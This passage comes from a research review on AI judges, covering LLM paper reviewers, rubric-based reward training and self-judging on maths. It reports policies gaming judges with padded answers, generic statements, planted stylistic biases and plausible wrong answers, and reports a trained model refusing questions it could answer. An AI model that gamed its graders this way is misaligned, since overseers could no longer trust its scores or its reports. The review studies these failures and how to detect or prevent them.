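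Sensitivity to wording would matter less if reviewers responded strongly to the evidence. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested this on 60 recent papers, with three sizes of Claude 5.5 as reviewers. They changed five numbers in the text of each paper to values that contradicted other parts of it. In a second version they deleted those numbers, and in a third they removed the experiments section and every table.

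More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. A review may repeat a wrong number as a finding without recognising that it is wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often the reviewers detected the contradiction.

Removing all the experiments and tables lowered every reviewer's score by less than 10 points. Nguyen and Bagci had decided in advance to count only reviewers that took off at least 10 points for the missing evidence, so their planned comparison between wrong and deleted numbers was inconclusive. On a ten-point scale, the penalty for five wrong numbers would be at most about 0.3 points, roughly what Li and colleagues' rewriters gained by emphasising evidence. The comparison is rough because the scales and reviewers differ, but it suggests that framing can change a score about as much as errors in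 the results do.

### What human readers made of the papers

None of the rewriting experiments above asked people to review the new versions. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) did compare AI reviews with human judgments, in a simulation of the whole publication process. It matched 100 human-written ICLR submissions with papers that a language model wrote on the same topics. GPT-5.5 played three reviewers, the authors replying to them, and an area chair. A model then used the reviews to revise papers whose scores averaged below 6, for up to six rounds.

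The AI reviewers scored the model-written papers higher than the human-written ones, but the human judges did not share this preference. The model-written papers contained no real findings, because the model had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. A cap kept its reported improvements no larger than those in the matched human papers. Polishing by a language model was also associated with higher scores.

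Scores rose after revision, and human evaluators found real improvements, particularly in papers that had started out weaker. The human evaluation matters because only low-scoring papers entered the revision rounds, so regression to the mean would have raised their scores anyway. However, human-written papers on subjects such as risk and fairness kept getting low scores through repeated rounds, although the human judges considered them valuable.

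*LLM-REVal* therefore doesn't show that rewriting only exploits the reviewer, or that a higher score means a better paper. Its revisions could change more than the wording, so human approval of them isn't evidence that people would approve of rewrites that only make the claims bolder.

### Is clarity a legitimate merit?

Defenders of rewriting can reply that a clearer paper deserves a higher score. Conferences ask reviewers to assess presentation, and a reader has to find the main result to judge it. Emphasising a comparison that was buried in a table may help the reader.

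The reviewers, however, seem to have treated confident framing as a sign of better science. If clarity explained the gains, they should appear mainly in the ratings for presentation, but Li and colleagues found that novelty stance and evidence framing moved the ratings for contribution and soundness more. Macharla Vasu and colleagues classified the comments in the reviews and found that both confident and native-style wording drew more praise for presentation, but this was almost unrelated to the change in overall rating (a correlation of 0.04).

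Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can improve a paper's readability, but object to automatic rewriting that no author checks, since authors are responsible for whatever it adds. They also report that rewriting made the 60 papers' abstracts and introductions 6.5% more similar to one another, which no single author would notice. A style that reviewers reward could therefore displace others, even if each paper became easier to read.

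It is not known how much of the gain reflects clearer writing. The direct way to find out would be to have experts review the original and rewritten versions of many papers, with no expert seeing both versions of the same paper. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study.

### Small gains near an acceptance threshold

Even an average gain of a few tenths of a point can matter a great deal when a score decides acceptance. Suppose a reviewer gives most papers a 4 or a 6 and the threshold is 6. An average gain of 0.4 points could then mean that one paper in five moves from rejection to acceptance while the rest keep their scores.

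In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, Opus 4.8 revised papers using its own reviews. GPT-5.5's average rating under the standard prompt rose by 0.38 points, and the share of papers it rated 6 or higher rose by 21 percentage points. When GPT-5.5 was both rewriter and reviewer, the same procedure lowered that share by 7 percentage points. Across all reviewers and both prompts, the share rose by 13 percentage points for Opus 4.8's rewrites and fell by 1 percentage point for GPT-5.5's.

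The effect also depends on how close a reviewer's ratings are to the acceptance threshold. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set the threshold at 4.5, close to Sonnet 4.6's average rating. For 21.0% of papers, Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version, and for 2.8% it accepted only the cautious version, although the two versions' average ratings differed by just 0.4 points. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL also clearly preferred confident wording, but they rated most papers far above the threshold, so their decisions almost never changed. Chance also changes some decisions. Sonnet 4.6 had no clear preference between the native and non-native versions, but it accepted only one of them in 16% of cases, split almost evenly between the two.

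These thresholds simplify how real conferences make decisions, since area chairs and programme committees weigh the written arguments as well as the scores, and reviewers usually disagree. But where AI scores influence decisions and places are limited, one author's gain is partly another's loss. If most authors used the same effective rewrite, they would lose most of their advantage over one another, and authors who kept their cautious wording would be at a disadvantage.

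## Training against rubrics: when completeness rises and quality does not

Training changes the model and so affects every later answer, whereas the rewriters in the peer review experiments changed one paper at a time. Rubrics are now a common source of reward in subjects such as medicine and science. The training runs described below all use GRPO, which compares different answers to the same prompt.

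### How a rubric becomes a reward

Many of the experiments below use RubricHub, a collection of model-written rubrics. When all weights are positive, the earlier rubric formula reduces to

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $g_k$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0.

*Rubric Dropout* prints a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Here are five of its 16 criteria, shortened, with weights invented for this example:

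| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that most cases occur between ages 1 and 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that cases peak between ages 2 and 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists at least three anatomical factors, numbered | 2 | No | Yes |
| Contains the exact phrase "ligament laxity" | 1 | No | Yes |
| Has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" | 1 | No | Yes |

The short answer gives the two age ranges in one sentence and scores 6 out of 10 points. The long answer scores all 10, though it may be no more useful to a parent who wanted the age range.

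All five are presence criteria, meaning they require the answer to contain something. Added text can satisfy a presence criterion but can't make the answer fail one it already meets, so it never lowers the reward, even if it is a false sentence about treatment. The full rubric also has one criterion that requires the answer to be brief and another that requires it to leave out unrelated treatment details. If each had a weight of 1, a long answer that failed both would still score 10/12, while the short answer would score 8/12.

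Most rubrics in the collection give most of their weight to presence criteria, which reward a response for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%.

### Credit that other judges reject

A policy can raise its rubric score by exploiting the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b.

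The held-out judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained model, gpt-oss-120b agreed with this panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and when it disagreed, it usually gave credit that the majority did not. The panel graded the trained models' answers with the same rubrics and formula as the training judge, so any gap between the panel's reward and the training judge's reward comes from the judges.

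To find out what training was adding, the researchers checked the policy every 25 steps on 300 test prompts. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 50 points and the whole panel rejects the credit for 20 of those points, the rate is 40%.

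| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of the gain under the weak judge transferred to the panel. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before falling to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and then lost a quarter of their gain, but stayed close to their peak under the strong judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge also rose by about 25 points.

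The rise in the rate is better evidence than its level. A judge that scores borderline criteria inconsistently will newly credit some of them by chance, and once the policy stops improving, these chance credits make up a larger share of the new credit. That could explain part of the rise, but not the fall in HealthBench scores.

The rates for the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because one dissenting panel member excludes a case. But they also compared the judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The unanimous panel scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, compared with 80.2 and 80.1 for gpt-oss-120b and 76.3 and 74.5 for GPT-4o-mini. When the panel and gpt-oss-120b disagree, the panel may therefore be the one that is wrong.

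Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so the researchers also looked for a signal in the policy that would show when to stop. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers, and computed the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference per token shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. This measure followed the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak, whereas the weak judge's reward did not indicate when to stop.

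### How judges come to give undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases of credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds of failure. One criterion in the data, for example, requires the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to haemodilution (thinner blood). The answers in this table are invented to show how each failure could occur with that criterion:

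| Failure | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, but not that the blood becomes thinner |
| The judge counts implied content as stated | 34.6% | Says that blood becomes thinner in pregnancy, leaving the judge to infer why |
| The judge accepts a loose match to the topic | 29.4% | Says that pregnancy changes the volume of a woman's blood |

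The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures come from the difficulty of checking rubrics, not from weaknesses particular to one model. The evidence is limited because a single model described every case, and the categories are broad enough to cover most ways of missing a specific requirement.

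*MetaRubric* (2026) explains how "vacuous credit", the points a judge awards to generic statements, affects training. If an answer that omits a required action gets the credit anyway, it can match or outscore an answer in its group that includes the action. When this happens repeatedly, the policy learns to write generic statements.

### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for gaps in the rubric itself by comparing the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging the same answers without it.

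The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three judges gave the trained model a lower overall rating. The decline was about twice as large after training with the weak judge as with the strong one. It was smaller in science, where the model trained with the strong judge still won 37.6% of comparisons. The medical model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench prompts.

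These judges had no rubric, but their instructions favoured the original model's style. The prompt listed concision and relevance as separate qualities, and judges were told to score an answer listing many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter and fully accurate one. No human readers compared the answers.

The same judges graded the same answers with and without the rubric, so the reversal was observed directly, but the evidence for its cause is correlational. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of them. The longer answers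 apparently contained more errors because they made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues say these patterns don't establish that the make-up of the rubrics caused the decline. They also trained each configuration only once.

### Changing the reward

Later experiments tested the explanation by changing the reward. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same medical prompts with a different judge, and training with the standard reward gave even worse results. When answers were judged without the rubric, the trained model won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original model, and its answers were almost four times as long.

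They describe the standard reward as a measure of recall, meaning how much of the wanted content the answer contains. Their alternative also measures precision $P$, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combines it with recall $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. To decide which sentences are necessary, the method gives each criterion one point of credit and splits it among the sentences that address it, so each sentence gets less credit when a point is repeated.

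The model trained this way won 68.0% of comparisons with the original. Its answers were less than half as long as those of the model trained with the standard reward, and its rubric coverage was slightly lower (32.5% against 35.7%).

Simpler changes helped little. From a baseline of 3.1%, the win rate rose to 8.5% when absence criteria were given more weight, and to 4.3% when two general criteria, for necessity and correctness, were added instead. The low weight on absence criteria is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. Extra weight may have helped little because a long answer nearly always breaks a rule against unnecessary content. If every answer in a group fails that criterion, it doesn't change their relative rewards, so GRPO can't learn from it.

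These win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues' new reward directly targets qualities named in their judge prompt, which is the same one Mahmoud and colleagues used. With a different prompt, the model trained on the new reward still won 84.8% of comparisons, but the win rate for another variant of the reward rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. Ryu and colleagues didn't test the standard reward with the second prompt, so it isn't known whether the model trained on it would still lose.

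*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up scores across criteria. With a summed score, a policy can miss the most important decision and make up the points with easy extras. Given the message "My baby has a fever", a policy trained on the standard reward wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

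The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from a harmless paraphrase.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that training didn't use:

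| Reward | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered a third or more of the lost appropriateness, but no version came close to the untrained model. Shortening the answers alone recovered almost none of it. This result is compatible with the gains from the precision reward, because that reward favours keeping the right sentences rather than just fewer sentences.

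The decline also depended on the subject. Two judges compared the models without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. In science they disagreed, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%, so a single judge's verdict without a rubric may be weak evidence of quality.

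### When the rubric itself is wrong

Language models write many training rubrics, and some of the criteria reward false claims. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied documents can't answer. One asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents mention no trials of preventing infection, but a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks for putting the probability of preventing infection at "0.0%", as if missing evidence proved the drug had no effect. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

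Depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics, 8% to 26% of 150 rubrics scored an unsupported answer at least as high as an honest one. The questions were designed to be unanswerable, and the model writing the unsupported answers could see the rubric, so the rate for ordinary questions could be much lower. The rate also depends on the checker. Three versions of it gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76% for the same 45 rubrics and answers.

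*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training by simulating how a policy would exploit them. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) instead balances the dimensions of a rubric during training, because a rising total score can hide uneven progress across them.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tackles a different weakness, which is that the criteria stay the same at every step. If "well organised" always earns points, a policy can learn to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the question. The method removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step and computes the reward from the rest:

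$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ stays and 0 if it drops out. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the held-out judge, graded answers to questions from two separate benchmarks. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the held-out scores were:

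| | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made little difference to the peak but slowed the decline that followed. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. With dropout, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better model than letting the dropout run continue, so dropout matters most when a developer can't afford a strong judge to find that peak.

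Many rubrics state one requirement several times in different words. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, two copies of a requirement are both dropped only about a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. A rival method, which gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most, did slightly worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

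Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The one exception is 50% dropout on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 for the run without dropout. Only the first run suggests a gain, of three points. The 2.8-point advantage of dropping similar criteria together also comes from this model, but an earlier pair of runs showed a 1.1-point disadvantage. The direction of the results across model sizes and subjects is more convincing than any single result.

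Dropout also can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. The held-out judge used rubrics too, so its scores don't show whether the answers became more concise or more relevant.

### Planting a known bias

In all these experiments, nobody knows the full set of the judge's biases or exactly when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they planted a bias themselves. One judge gives an ordinary rubric score, a second checks only for a chosen feature, and the policy receives

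$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present. The features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and on health questions (HealthBench), with one bias per run.

In six of the eight runs, the biased reward kept rising while the clean reward stalled or fell. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which both the gap between the rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

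| Run | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. On both datasets, the more closely a feature was associated with good answers, the earlier it took hold. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it. If natural biases work the same way, a policy would most easily come to overuse properties that usually accompany quality, such as broad coverage. But there were only six runs, and chance alone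 would produce this order on both datasets one time in 36.

After onset, features seemed to spread faster when the model could produce them more easily. The fixed format spread most slowly, and the model produced it 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

The model also ended up less capable when it hacked the reward. Training on the clean reward raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

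Because the onset is known, CHERRL can also test methods of detecting it. An AI agent that saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean reward, placed the onset within 20 steps of the true one on average. Simpler monitors that examined sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six cases.

A policy can find a half-point bonus for a single feature much more easily than the small, overlapping biases of a real judge. The "clean" judge is also a language model with biases of its own, and most of the results come from one small policy. CHERRL therefore shows how a policy can find and exploit a bias, but not how often ordinary training leads to the same result.

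## Wrong answers and empty responses that several judges accept

Most of the rubric experiments relied on another model's opinion to determine whether the answers had improved. School mathematics is simpler to check because a program can compare each final answer with an answer key that the judge never sees.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts and audited it with a hidden answer key. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, then judged them without a reference solution. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to prefer the accepted ones.

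Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning and made it answer in a short fixed format to keep accuracy low, so that there would be many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

On 1,319 test questions, training raised the judge's pass rate from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

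The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before training and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a similar experiment. Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. A Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted an answer that correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

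Wang found the same pattern without switching off the policy's reasoning. Wang used GRPO to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new questions never rose by more than four points. With OLMo-2 1B, one of the weaker judges, acceptance reached 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

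Rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so it failed to improve under the judges because of their verdicts. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. It may not have been able to learn much from such short training under any reward, but that wouldn't explain why its accuracy collapsed under weak judges.

### How far the errors transferred

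Zhou had other models judge the same answers, without any further training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs. The last column shows each judge's increase divided by the training judge's increase.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Share of the increase that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | – |
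| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 35% |

Every answer counted here is wrong, so any gain that transferred to other judges is error. More of the gain transferred to the larger Qwen models than to Gemma or Llama, which suggests that part of the error is specific to the Qwen family. The percentages are rough, partly because Gemma accepted so many wrong answers at the start that its rate had less room to rise.

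A panel that passed an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it passed 44% of the wrong answers before training. After training, it passed 55% of them in this run and 65% on average over three runs. It also passed about 64% of the correct answers after training, so its verdict was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Using this panel as the training judge raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a held-out judge, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

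### Plausibility as a shared signal

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference solution responds to how plausible an answer looks. Let $s$ be the plausibility of a wrong answer and $q_i(s)$ the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. If every judge is more likely to accept more plausible answers, and their verdicts are otherwise independent, then

$$P(\text{all accept}) = \mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\prod_i q_i(s)\Bigr] \ \ge\ \prod_i \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[q_i(s)\bigr]$$

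The right-hand side is the result for fully independent judges with the same acceptance rates. For example, suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of plausible wrong answers and 30% of implausible ones. If half the wrong answers are plausible, each judge accepts 60% of all wrong answers. Independent judges would all accept the same wrong answer 22% of the time, but these three would do so 38% of the time. If training makes 90% of the wrong answers plausible, each judge accepts 84%, and all three accept 66%.

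A majority vote has the same weakness, because no rule that counts each acceptance in an answer's favour can reject an answer that every judge accepts.

All three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, only modestly more than the roughly 497 expected if judges with the same individual acceptance rates had acted independently. The panel failed mainly because training had raised those rates for all three judges at once. In the example, too, once nearly all the wrong answers look plausible, even independent judges with the same rates would all accept 59% of them. A shared signal can therefore make a panel fail even if its members' errors are only weakly correlated on individual answers.

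More capable judges are harder to mislead. In Wang's experiment, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, and larger judges did better than smaller ones from the same model family. But even the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, still accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training.

### How large the gap can become

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy $a$ depends on the judge's false-positive rate $f$ and the share $m$ of right answers that it rejects:

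$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \ \le\ 1-a$$

If 20% of the answers are right, the gap can't exceed 80 points, and if 90% are right, it can't exceed 10. This limit is simple arithmetic, since a judge can't pass more than all the answers. What Zhou's experiments add is how close to the limit training brings the gap:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
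|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths, short format | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths, short format | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap in the third row is small because there were few wrong answers to accept. The judge still accepted 54% of them, so a small gap doesn't mean that it recognises wrong answers.

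Low accuracy also doesn't guarantee a large gap. Llama 3.1 8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and its gap grew less. When Zhou repeated the procedure with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not change significantly in the other two. Zhou therefore suggests estimating the risk from the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted before training, $f(1-a)$.

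### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer when uncertain barely helped. The remedy that worked was making the judge write its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and accept the candidate's only if the two matched. In the pictures example, a judge that had written 41 would have to reject 31.

| What the Qwen3-4B judge does | Wrong answers accepted after training |
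|---|---|
| Scores the answer it sees | 90.6% |
| Is told to solve the problem before scoring | 71.9% |
| Writes its own answer first, with the candidate in view | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the candidate | 1.0% |

The two middle rows come from a subset of 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. But the last row comes from the full test set, where the judge also accepted 97% of the correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved similarly, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to commit first.

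If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the candidate, the judge can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when working independently, which puts the limit near 7%. The judge that was only told to solve the problem before judging accepted wrong answers at ten times that rate, so the candidate must have influenced its verdicts. Zhou calls this influence anchoring.

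Anchoring may not explain the whole improvement. The ordinary judge had to return a score followed by an explanation, in a fixed format of at most 256 tokens, so it had little room to work out the answer before scoring. The commit-first method also replaced the judge's score with a strict test of whether two answers matched.

The difference in ability between the policy and the judge was also unusual. Qwen3-4B got 93% of the problems right as an independent solver but only about 20% in the short format it had to use as the policy. A policy that could reason freely would give fewer wrong answers, and a larger share of them might be mistakes that the judge would make too.

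Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, provide broader evidence that judges don't make full use of what they know. They tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, and most were too willing to call an answer correct. After controlling for whether the answer being judged was right, they found only a weak relationship between whether a judge could answer a question itself and whether it correctly judged another model's answer. Giving the judge its own earlier answer as a reference made the relationship much stronger.

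Having the judge commit to its own answer first also worked as a training reward. In Zhou's experiment, a judge that solved the problems without seeing the candidates accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three training runs. This reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

### Where the remedy needs a checkable answer

Having a judge commit to its own answer before grading helps only if the judge can usually solve the task. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Lin and colleagues found that using the judge's own answer as a reference improved its verdicts only if it answered more than about half the questions correctly. Less accurate judges too often rejected right answers because their own were wrong. The threshold will probably differ for other tasks.

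Zhou found a similar limit in programming. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge chose among them. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, the share of programs it passed exceeded the share that passed real tests by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the best of 16. The share of chosen programs that worked barely changed, from 27% to 29%. When this judge wrote its own solution first, the gap grew slightly, to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same step reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 38 points to 23.

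The larger judge's remaining gap was much bigger than on school maths. A computer can check whether two integers are equal, but two correct programs can look completely different, so a judge that has written its own solution still has to decide whether the other one works. Essays and research reports usually have no single answer for the judge to commit to. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or to tests that a computer can run, but leaves this for future work.

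### Which errors carry over to new questions

A policy could also raise its pass rate by memorising particular wrong answers that the judge accepts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that such gains are mostly limited to the training questions. They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say they didn't know. On the training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

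Graders' preferences about the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When a grader rewarded length, the policy's answers to new questions became longer in all eight runs. Zhou also tested on new questions, so the policy in that study must have learned something more general than a list of accepted answers. It may have learned a convincing way of laying out a calculation, which would fit both results.

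Judges' doubts about a whole category of question also carried over to the trained model, and here the shared error was rejecting right answers. One strict judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. It rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying that it didn't know, it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

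To check that these twelve verdicts were responsible, they held all the others fixed and set only the twelve by hand. With a milder overall standard, rejecting all twelve instead of accepting them raised the share of refused capitals from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges shared the doubt. Policies trained with the majority vote refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate looked normal.

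Yue and Vance also tried a reward that needs no judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples agreed. On average, this worked about as well as training with the real answer key, and the models kept about nine in ten of the capitals. It failed in one of six settings, where the model was often confidently wrong. Like Zhou's remedy, it requires short answers that a program can compare.

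### High scores for not doing the task

Many requests, such as those for creative writing, have no answer key. In their study of reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues therefore used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the reference judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores it gave answers, from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. The others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first and were trained on the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores.

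On ordinary answers, judges with and without reasoning reproduced the scores about equally well. On an agreement measure where 1 is perfect, the best judge without reasoning reached 0.88, and the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 and 0.89.

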